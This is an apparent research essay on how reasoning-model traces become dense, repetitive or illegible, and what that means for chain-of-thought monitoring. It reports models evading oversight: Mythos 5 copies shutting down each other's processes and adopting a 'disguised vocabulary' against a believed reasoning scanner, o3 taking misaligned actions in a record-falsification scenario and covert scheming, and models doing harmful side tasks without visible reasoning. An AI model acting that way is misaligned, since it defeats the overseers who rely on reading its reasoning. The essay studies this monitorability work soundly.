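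An informal experiment tested this on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The experimenter gave the same prompts to a reasoning-trained 4B model and an instruction-tuned one, told the second to think before answering, and counted how often each token appeared. The entropy of these frequencies was about 0.7 bits lower in the reasoning-trained model's traces, whereas compression should raise it. Traces from Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than ordinary answers or continuations by the base model.

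This measure ignores the order of the tokens, so it gives only an upper bound on the information per token. In an endless alternation of "yes" and "no", each word makes up half the text, so the frequency entropy is 1 bit. But the first word determines all the others, so they carry no information. A fall in the upper bound therefore doesn't show that the information per token fell. If the frequency entropy fell from 9.0 to 8.3 bits, the entropy of each token given the ones before it could still have risen from 1 to 2 bits.

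The measure also changes little when a text loses function words. Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of a text and the other tokens have an entropy of 9 bits. The whole text then has an entropy of 8.84 bits, and deleting every "the" raises it by only 0.16 bits. *ENTRA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B writes many similar verification passages, and notes that repetitive text tends to have lower entropy. A trace could therefore lose its function words and still score lower because it contains more checks.

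The experimenter considers the result weak evidence and suggests that reinforcement learning may first remove variation that only makes text pleasant to read, such as varied adjectives, and compress the reasoning itself later. Entropy would then fall before it rises. Testing this requires many saved versions from a single training run, and the experimenter found no public model with them.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tracks density during training, though with explicit pressure to be brief. With the stronger of two methods, a 4B Qwen model's traces shrank from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 1,800. The share of "core" tokens, which a probe rated as important, rose from about 0.84 to more than 0.92. The traces got denser, but the number of core tokens also fell by about half, from roughly 3,100 to 1,560. About three quarters of the tokens removed by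 training were core tokens. The probe also set the token budget during training, so it is not an independent measure of the result.

### Predictability in context

A better measure of density uses the probability of each token given all the text before it. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) calculated this for 10,000 traces from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. Outside the stock phrases they analysed separately, entropy averaged 1.27 bits per token. The maximum for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens is 17.2 bits, so these tokens are about 93 percent redundant by Shannon's formula.

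The Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues measured had 3.7 bits per token, but comparing them with the traces is not quite fair because people wrote the stories, while QwQ-32B scored its own traces, which are easier for it to predict. There is also no matching figure for the model before reinforcement learning. Still, the traces carried far fewer bits per token than their vocabulary allows.

Stock phrases such as "let us verify" made up 15.2 percent of the tokens. In phrases of 16 or more tokens, the tokens after the first had 79 percent less entropy than tokens outside phrases. Zhao and colleagues added 250 frequent phrases to the vocabulary as single tokens and trained three models to use them. Traces then used 8.1 percent fewer tokens on average but still read as complete sentences, which shows that developers can save some tokens without removing any words. Accuracy hardly changed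 on average, so the extra forward passes these phrases had provided were probably not very useful. However, one model lost 3.3 points on MATH-500, and most of the accuracy comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a change of 2 points.

### Where DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand comes from

The essay that examined DeepSeek-V3.2's abbreviations, such as "Dg" for "Dog", also measured how the model's style changes within a trace. As the model worked through puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it used forms of "to be" less often and omitted the space after punctuation more often. DeepSeek had trained the model with a length penalty, so compression is the obvious explanation.

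The essay argues that the model is imitating human notes instead, since the abbreviations often save no tokens. The model also occasionally slips into Chinese, sometimes with typing errors. In one trace, it wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, which means roughly "don't know either". The final characters are both pronounced *dào*. People often type Chinese by spelling out its sound, which makes it easy to pick the wrong character. A model does not use a keyboard, so the error probably comes from text a person typed.

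This evidence concerns the origin of the shorthand, not why the model uses it so much. A length penalty can favour a style that it did not create. In the essay's comparison, spelling out the abbreviations cut a passage from 92 tokens to 89, but any missing verbs stayed missing. If the same passage took a hypothetical 130 tokens in full sentences, notes with abbreviations would save 38 tokens and notes with full words would save 41, so the penalty would strongly favour either kind of notes over prose but hardly distinguish between them. A model could therefore learn to write like a person taking notes, wasteful abbreviations included, because the notes are shorter overall.

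The change within a trace does not settle the question either, because the same weights write the beginning and the end. A better test is to apply length pressure and then remove it. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) did this with other models by alternating training for accuracy with training for brevity. During compression, the models wrote fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" and used "but" less often. When training for accuracy resumed, the language largely returned to normal. But the shortest responses to easy problems stayed short, so a model can retain some of the reduction in length without the clipped style. Since length pressure can produce shorthand, it is a plausible cause of DeepSeek-V3.2's style too.

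### Where the information falls in a trace

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, asked whether successful reasoning traces spread information evenly, as the uniform information density hypothesis holds for speech. They averaged the entropy of the tokens in each step and rescaled the averages so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. They then calculated the variance over the whole trace and counted unusually large jumps between neighbouring steps. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 when they used these measures to choose one of five traces per problem:

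| Trace chosen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 40% | 67% |
| Fewest jumps | 53% | 69% |
| Most jumps | 27% | 63% |
| Most uneven overall | 52% | 70% |
| Most even overall | 33% | 66% |

Correct traces tended to change smoothly from step to step, but their entropy fell toward zero by the end, possibly because a model that has found its answer spends the rest of the trace confirming it. Overall unevenness did not consistently help. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on another mathematics competition, the most uneven traces were right only 18 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the most even.

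Gwak and colleagues then told the models to explain their reasoning to a listener. Qwen3-8B's traces had 29 percent fewer jumps but were 6 percent more uneven overall, although the hypothesis predicts that having a listener would make them more even. Its accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent, and the other model's fell from 41 to 37. They conclude that explaining and reasoning have different objectives, but four points is a small difference to base this on. Fewer jumps and greater overall unevenness had both gone with correct answers, yet accuracy fell, so these patterns seem to be signs of successful reasoning rather than causes of it.

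### Going over the same ground

Much of the predictable text in these traces repeats earlier content. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical R1 trace as a long first cycle that reaches an interim answer, followed by shorter cycles that reconsider it. The paper uses "rumination" for cycles that return to an idea the model has already examined. In one school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 correctly found the total, 3 bolts, then repeatedly reconsidered what "half that much" referred to.

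Reconsidering can also introduce errors. One problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. R1 first got 720, which is correct, but by its twentieth cycle it had also arrived at 240 and 480.

On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more five-word sequences and used a less varied vocabulary. Length may explain part of this repetition, or rumination, since harder problems usually get longer traces and longer texts repeat more sequences. But it cannot explain all of it, because rumination did not simply rise with length across four kinds of task.

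Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how soon a model could have stopped. They cut correct traces after each step and made the model answer immediately. If it first answered correctly after step k of N, they counted 1 − k/N of the trace as redundant. They also gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average redundancy on MATH-500:

| Model that wrote the trace | For the model itself | For GPT-4o mini |
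|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 91% | 31% |

These figures probably overstate the waste. For QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 model, a single step was enough for at least half the traces, which suggests these models could have solved many of the problems with hardly any trace. The method also stops at the first correct answer, even if the model would have changed its answer after the next step. On the hardest problems, R1 needed 19 steps on average, compared with 1.6 on the easiest.

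The gap between Qwen3 and GPT-4o mini as readers is more informative. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's partial traces suit the way Qwen3 itself reads. Alternatively, Qwen3 may be able to finish the problem without writing out the remaining steps when GPT-4o mini cannot. In both cases, GPT-4o mini needs text that Qwen3 could have left out.

Zhai and colleagues also claim to prove that no model that stops after a finite average time is optimal when the reward ignores length, but their setup contains a counterexample. A problem requires K successful steps, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A model that stops as soon as it has K successes always earns the full reward, after K/p attempts on average, or eight when K = 4 and p = 0.5. The claim could hold for a model that cannot detect whether its steps have succeeded. If it can, the reward merely fails to discourage extra text,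 as in the earlier calculation with λ = 0.

*APR* (2026) uses a stricter definition of redundancy, counting only the text after the answer stops changing. By this measure, nearly 45 percent of the text generated by a 1.5B model distilled from R1 was redundant. Of the traces that never finished, 23.2 percent already contained the correct answer. Such responses earn no reward under a length limit, so the limit can discourage excessive checking as well as small words.

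Repeated checks explain only part of the excess length in traces. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps depend on which in traces from three models. Repeated steps accounted for only 6.6 percent of a trace on average, while steps that were removable or in an inefficient order accounted for 49 percent. In the longest third of traces, the shares were 19.2 and 72.6 percent. But an AI judge saw the whole trace before deciding which steps were removable, and a dead end may look unnecessary only once the solution is known.

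Newer models do not all write at such length. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that, on a problem about apple trees, an updated version of R1 averaged 3,104 tokens, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 268. The GPT-OSS trace dropped many words and most formatting, but still checked that the smallest number, the largest number and the total were consistent. The open models showed no common trend towards brevity. Nous Research found that, over several generations, DeepSeek's and Qwen's models had come to use more tokens, while closed models had come to use fewer.

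### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

In a study by Roytburg and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's short traces were among the least useful to the small models Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Each reasoning model's score was the small models' average accuracy when they continued its traces from many different points. The study covered 84,396 traces on mathematics, science and logic problems, but the scores used only problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved.

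The six models with the shortest traces had the six lowest scores. Across models and datasets, the correlation between trace length and score was +0.68. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39.

Some of the advantage of long traces comes from how the score works. Suppose two traces reach the answer at step 10, but one ends at step 12 and the other keeps checking until step 40. If the researchers cut after every step, the answer appears in 3 of 12 portions of the first trace and 31 of 40 portions of the second. The extra checking raises the score without making the reasoning clearer. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues used only the portions before the correct answer appeared. The new ranking still had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original, so early answers explain only part of the difference.

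In another test, small models judged whether traces were correct. On mathematics problems with deliberately inserted errors, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms about traces from higher-scoring models. The correlation between a model's score and the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. On logic puzzles, higher scores again went with fewer false alarms, but not with more errors caught. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit disappeared after adjusting for length. A small model cannot verify a claim without the necessary facts, even if the trace presents it clearly.

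Short traces therefore seem to work less well for weaker readers, at least when those readers know enough to follow the argument. But GPT-OSS-120B leaves out both words and intermediate reasoning, and the study did not test the effects of these omissions separately. Repeating the test with only the function words restored would show how much harm leaving them out does. All the readers were language models, and people may have more trouble with missing words than models do.

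## Reports from frontier models: illegible traces and the dispute over their cause

The strangest reasoning traces come from companies that keep most of their models' traces private. Outsiders see excerpts and counts but know little about the models' training, so even people who agree on what the traces look like disagree about why they look that way.

### Shifted meanings and loops in o3

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025. The model's traces contain words such as "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "parted" in places where they make no sense in English. While working out the shape of a ring-shaped molecule, for example, o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted" and then "Let's marinade."

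Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI compared how often words appear in o3's traces and in web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces. At that ratio, ignoring context, each occurrence would be log2(60,000), or about 16 bits, more surprising to a reader who expects ordinary English than to a predictor fitted to o3's word frequencies. A word that confuses other readers can therefore be fairly predictable for the model.

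Such counts easily miss familiar words that have taken on new meanings. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked for such words in versions of o3 saved during its training for capabilities, before any safety training. o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be judging its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces to notice this. They also found that o3 used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation. In their five test scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

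This is semantic drift, and it did not make the traces more compact. "Watchers" is no shorter than "graders", and in one scenario the traces stayed about the same length while reasoning about graders and monitors became steadily more common.

The released version of o3 also repeats itself. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked it to work out the meaning of a string of odd words that it often uses. It looked for acrostics and ciphers, then wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. The last 13 copies (182 words) are almost perfectly predictable, so this part of the trace is very poorly compressed.

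OpenAI later published a few traces from before o3's safety training. They already use "Myself" and "Redwood" in odd ways, but Schoen reports that long loops were far rarer at that stage and attributes most of the loops to the safety training. That training used deliberative alignment, a method for getting o3 to reason about written safety policies, and according to Schoen it included training directly on example traces. Training meant to make the model safer seems to have made its reasoning harder to read, which surprised Schoen. OpenAI has published too few traces for outsiders to check how large the change was.

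### Later OpenAI models

Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published by the evaluator METR, contain some of the same odd words. GPT-5's traces also contain rows of dots, nearly always in blocks of 16. If block length hardly varies, the dots carry almost no information, but they could still serve as filler that allows more parallel computation. Two published traces from GPT-5.2 have none of the odd words but otherwise resemble o3's.

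Apollo Research found that 0.55 percent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often fit the meaning of the surrounding English sentence, so they replace English words without reducing the number of words. They were more common when the reasoning had broken down into loops, which suggests that at least some of them are symptoms of the breakdown and not a more efficient way to write.

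A comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the strangeness of the traces peaked with o3, and that strange traces are not necessarily hard to monitor. In OpenAI's study of monitorability, o3 was about as monitorable as o4-mini and Kimi K2.

### Jargon and symbols in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, published in June, describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning during very long attempts in a few reinforcement learning environments. The model used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis.

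The worst case was a card puzzle, where most attempts with long reasoning near the end of training began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. In the published excerpt, "K♣→t2" appears to mean moving the king of clubs to the second column, and "{6♠ J♦ 9♥}" appears to list the cards in the spare spaces. Both would take many more words to write out. A player has to keep track of such facts through many moves, so this notation may be good compression.

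Other parts of the excerpt are not compressed. They include rows of skull emojis, the letter F five times in a row, a long scream and the German curse "verdammt". Hyphens replace most of the spaces, which probably saves no tokens, because many tokenizers store a word and the space before it as one token, while a hyphen often needs its own. The text looks extremely dense to a person, but we would have to count its tokens with Claude's tokenizer to know whether it is shorter than plain notes.

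The model typically went back to ordinary prose shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. This fits Andresen's argument that listeners keep a language stable, since people and programs must be able to use those parts of the output. But the separation is not complete, because people who tried the model before its release also complained of dense writing that was hard to follow in places.

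The change was milder in general use. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's traces as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than those of earlier models, but only rarely almost completely illegible. In one test, Anthropic gave several Claude models mathematics and physics questions with known solution paths, and a language model checked the traces for those paths. Among correct answers, it found a known path in Mythos 5's traces about as often as in the other models' traces.

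The UK AI Security Institute still concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, for reasons that have little to do with the density of its traces. Mythos 5 could often complete both an assigned task and a harmful side task without any reasoning in the trace. It also followed 64 percent of instructions that restricted its trace, such as a ban on certain words, compared with 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

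Traces have not become less legible with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that illegible thinking was slightly more common in these models than in Claude Opus 5 but less common than in Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

### Jose's comparison of 14 models

Jose (2025) used a language model to grade the legibility of traces from 14 reasoning models, with higher scores for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and R1 averaged 4.30, compared with 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the smaller models distilled from R1. Claude models were the exception, with traces that stayed legible. Even models with illegible traces wrote readable final answers. Traces tended to be less legible on harder questions.

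To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose removed it from the traces and made the model answer using only the legible text. Accuracy fell by 53 percent. The loss of the strange words may not explain the drop, because the cuts also removed any real steps in the same passages and left the model with unfamiliar text. Cutting an equal amount of legible text from similar places would have shown how much of the drop came from the cutting itself.

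Another of Jose's results suggests that the illegible text did not help models reason better. When a model answered the same question many times, its less legible traces were neither more nor less likely to lead to the right answer. If illegible text were a better language for reasoning, those traces should have succeeded more often.

Others have struggled to reproduce the illegibility. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's traces are long but fluent, even on hard questions. Jose's examples look to nostalgebraist like words picked almost at random from the vocabulary, a known symptom of badly configured servers. Jose had used OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, and nostalgebraist had seen the same kind of nonsense from some of them, in answers as well as traces.

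Jose replied that some providers returned legible traces, but that they were running quantized versions of R1, in which the weights are stored less precisely. The providers not marked as quantized returned illegible traces fairly consistently. Jose also found less illegibility at a low temperature, a setting that makes the software choose likely tokens more often, so random sampling seems to contribute. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn then read hundreds of traces from other open models, partly to reproduce Jose's results, and found nothing comparable.

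If a faulty server was responsible, the nonsense is not evidence of what reinforcement learning does to language. But removing pure noise should not have hurt accuracy, so either the passages contained useful steps or the cutting itself lowered accuracy. The 53 percent drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models develop a useful private language.

### Six possible causes

In the typology of strange traces mentioned earlier, 1a3orn lists six possible causes, each with different implications for redundancy:

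| Possible cause | What the strange text would be | Implication for redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| A new, better language | Words or symbols that let the model reason in fewer tokens | Redundancy falls, and deleting the text removes reasoning |
| Spandrels | Leftovers that training reinforced by accident | Redundancy rises, and a model could learn to do without the text |
| Context refresh | Filler that separates a failed approach from the next attempt | Redundancy rises, but the filler helps, and other filler should work as well |
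| Deliberate obfuscation | Text chosen to hide the reasoning from people | The text looks useless to people but is informative to the model |
| Natural drift | Random changes in how the model uses words | Redundancy has no reason to rise or fall, and training runs differ |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned behaviours that interfere with each other | Incoherent passages appear, and deleting them should do no harm |

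The repetition in o3 is hard to reconcile with a new, better language, because a language that saved tokens would not repeat the same phrase 14 times. Spandrels and context refresh both explain the loops better. After the loop in nostalgebraist's example, o3 wrote that it should think more simply and tried another cipher. But it later fell into several more loops, so if the repetition cleared the way for new ideas, the effect did not last. Replacing such a loop with equally long neutral filler would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model did just as well with the filler, the words themselves would not matter, and if it also did just as well with the loop deleted, the extra tokens would not matter either.

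Schoen agrees that o3's long, identical repetitions of odd words probably do nothing, but is certain that some other uses of those words carry meaning. For example, when o3 reasons that watchers might check its work, deleting "watchers" would change the thought. Schoen also thinks o3 often uses "Myself" for the part of the model that writes the trace and "ChatGPT" for the part that answers the user. But in most of the examples nostalgebraist had seen, "Myself" was either part of a nonsensical loop or interchangeable with "I".

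Whether o3 understands its own odd words is also disputed. When nostalgebraist asked it to explain them, it seemed as confused as a person would be. Schoen objects that a model may treat words in a user's message differently from words in its own trace. But nostalgebraist also saw o3 use the odd words in a trace about those same words, and o3 didn't notice the connection.

There is little evidence that o3 was hiding its reasoning. Schoen reports that o3's odd terms were more common on graduate-level science questions than in tests of deception. Anthropic does describe one incident in which a model tried something like obfuscation. Several copies of Mythos 5 were working on mathematics problems in a shared workspace and began shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a safeguard was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised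 vocabulary". This shows that a model may change its wording when it thinks its reasoning is being monitored, but it does not explain the card puzzle, where the model seemed to be concentrating on the cards.

Several causes can also act together. 1a3orn suggests that a phrase could begin as a spandrel, become useful as filler and later acquire a meaning. In the card puzzle, the notation for moves may have spread because it was useful, while the skulls may have spread by accident.

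### Is drift the default?

Schoen holds that reinforcement learning for correct answers makes the meanings of words drift unless developers act to prevent it. Schoen does not expect models to invent an entirely new language, and thinks developers could probably limit drift without losing much performance. Length penalties may also compress the traces, but Schoen considers drift the harder problem for readers, because it makes the traces like someone else's personal shorthand.

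Evidence for this view comes from more than one company. In o3's traces, word meanings shifted before OpenAI's safety training began. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces hard to read and took several steps to make R1's more legible. Meta's team reports that gibberish in its coding model CWM usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later in training, gibberish could become more common again when some responses containing it succeeded, especially on software engineering tasks.

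Both nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think legibility depends more on the text a model starts from and the details of its training. They see o3 as an outlier. According to nostalgebraist, traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families are much closer to ordinary English than o3's, although some of these models are more capable. Strange language therefore cannot be necessary for good reasoning at that level. Both suspect that flaws in OpenAI's training produced o3's style. They accept the report about CWM as evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but not as evidence that it usually does.

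The GPT-5 models may not be independent examples of drift. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained them partly on o3's traces. If so, they may have inherited their odd words from o3, and counting each model as a new example would count the same evidence several times. 1a3orn also regards "watchers" as jargon, which people invent all the time while still speaking English.

The two sides disagree partly about how much a trace must change to count as illegible. When a few dozen words shift in meaning, most sentences stay readable, and the two sides agree on this more than their tone suggests. For oversight, though, it matters which words shift. If a monitor searches traces for mentions of graders and the model calls them "scoreboards", the monitor can miss the passages it was built to find.

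### Undisclosed training on traces

Both views are hard to test because developers rarely describe everything that affected a model's traces. When a model writes clear English, Schoen suspects that its developer trained on the traces, deliberately or not. But nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory too hard to refute, because illegible traces would support it and legible ones would only suggest that the developer had trained on them without saying so.

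Claude was the main test case. Anthropic had said that from Claude 4.5 onwards it stopped directly supervising traces during reinforcement learning, although it still trained these models on traces from earlier ones before that stage. Their traces remained legible, and nostalgebraist took this as evidence that a good starting point is enough to keep traces legible.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were limited to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the code included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does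 not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

An error in even 8 percent of episodes could affect style. Suppose a readable trace earned 0.03 more reward on average in the affected episodes. By the same calculation as for a habit of dropping small words, about 560 affected episodes of each style would be enough to detect the difference. Training would reach that number after about 7,000 episodes of each style, which is few for a frontier model. The habit of writing readable traces might also spread to other tasks, as brevity did in GPT-OSS-120B. But no one outside Anthropic knows whether the affected rewards favoured readable traces.

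The text the model started from was also subject to training pressure. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from earlier models, some of which it had selected using filters that could see the reasoning. Those models had learned from their predecessors, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. Schoen concludes that Anthropic may never have had a model whose traces were free of significant training pressure. But nostalgebraist's idea of a good starting point also involves inheriting a readable style from earlier traces. Claude's legibility fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

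Fable 5's denser traces do not settle the dispute. If Anthropic had removed the error before training Fable 5, then on Schoen's account its traces would be less readable. But longer tasks could also make traces less readable, since the worst passages came from very long attempts.

The loops in o3 suggest that training on traces can also have the opposite effect from the one a developer wants. It therefore matters how a developer applied pressure, since imitating example traces, filtering them and rewarding them may have different effects.

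Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved the problems just as well. At least on these problems, the model was not relying on a code hidden in its exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps the content of each step, so the test cannot show whether the trace leaves anything out.

Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, its reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, and its misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Because traces can omit reasoning, OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. A similar doubt applies to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which reports that training o3 to reason about rules against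 scheming cut covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent. The company acknowledges that this result depends on being able to read and trust the traces, and urges developers to keep reasoning transparent.

A controlled experiment could distinguish between the two accounts of drift. Developers would start several runs from the same model, train half first on readable traces and half on traces like o3's, and then reward only correct answers, without letting any grader see the reasoning. If meanings drifted in all the runs, Schoen would be right that drift is the default. If the runs that started with readable traces stayed readable, even after as much reinforcement learning as o3 received, the starting text would matter more.

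## Comparisons across models: do stronger models need the words less?

The UK AI Security Institute expected Claude Mythos 5 to be hard to monitor, partly because the model could do so much without writing down any reasoning. Each token gives a transformer another forward pass, which is one reason to keep writing, but that reason weakens as models become able to do more in a single pass. Tests on already trained models provide limited evidence of this. Dropping proper grammar reduced GPT-4o's accuracy much less than that of the weaker GPT-4o mini. Both models still wrote out steps, so a more direct comparison removes the trace entirely.

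### Answering at once

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, made models answer easy mathematics problems immediately and expressed the results as a time horizon. This is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves half the time. The method comes from the evaluator METR and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

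Here t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as problems get longer. If h is 6 minutes and b is 1, the model solves 67 percent of 3-minute problems and 20 percent of 24-minute ones. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long the median AIME participant would take on each problem, rather than timing people, and thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable.

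GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AI Security Institute's December report. The best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks and puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left few tasks hard enough to show where its success rate falls to half. The institute had earlier estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone, but warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate that estimate.

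A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may not contain 40 minutes of dependent steps. The student may spend most of that time on approaches that fail, whereas a model may recognise the right approach at once or try several in parallel. But recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups in which each answer is the key to the next.

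### Perplexity and unwritten steps

Much of the explanation seems to lie in pretraining, where developers track progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the average surprisal in natural logarithms instead of bits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sets out the calculation, which for a text of N tokens is

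log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln(p_i)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 to the last three words of "I really like chocolate". The log-perplexity is 0.77, and the perplexity, e raised to that power, is 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time.

Lower perplexity might make a trace less necessary because the human writing that models learn to predict often leaves out the working. If a document contains the line "8,734 × 6,892 = 60,194,728", a model can predict the digits well only by doing the multiplication inside its forward passes. Pretraining therefore rewards unwritten computation wherever people have published a result without the steps.

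Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this effect in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Their two proxies for monitorability were the ability to reason without a trace and controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace may contain. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability.

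Wang, Low and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can keep a topic out of its trace when told to may never do so unprompted. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

In December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence that base models with lower perplexity become models that can do more without a trace. Draganover treats this relationship as causal and urges all leading developers to publish both numbers for their models. The causal claim is plausible given what pretraining rewards, but a strong correlation across released models does not establish it, because newer base models tend to differ from older ones in size, data and architecture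 all at once. Comparing saved versions from a single pretraining run would remove most of these differences.

If the link is causal, traces may be quickly becoming less necessary. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 base models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which means the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and then by about 17 percent a year.

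Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, though they are nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which do much of their work in writing. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Astra's jump in unwritten reasoning followed in the same year. That timing fits OpenAI's explanation, though the evidence comes from one company's models.

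The curve has weaknesses. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that scores on web text, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated across 19 open-weight reasoning models, so Ord's objection may not matter much.

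Ivanov's main result is that, among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Roughly half of the progress therefore did not depend on lower perplexity. Some of that half probably came from better use of the trace, though the index does not separate written from unwritten reasoning.

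As perplexity falls, text also becomes more redundant to models but not to people. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. A better predictor can fill in more of a text it hasn't seen, and so can an identical copy of it, which Shannon called an identical twin. People have not become better at guessing. With each better base model, there are therefore more steps that the model could omit without loss to itself but that a person would still need.

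### Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

Architecture could have a similar effect. A looped transformer gains depth by feeding the output of a block of layers back through it before emitting a token. Running 40 layers three times makes a pass 120 layers deep but requires the weights of only 40, so a smaller, cheaper model can do more computation per token.

Loops also remove a bottleneck. A written token carries at most about 17 bits back to the low layers, whereas a loop returns thousands of numbers for every position. Asked who was king of England when the author of *Paradise Lost* was born, an ordinary model may identify Milton in a high layer, after the layers that could have supplied his date of birth. It then has to write "Milton" and start another pass. A looped model could look up the date on the next loop without writing the name in the trace.

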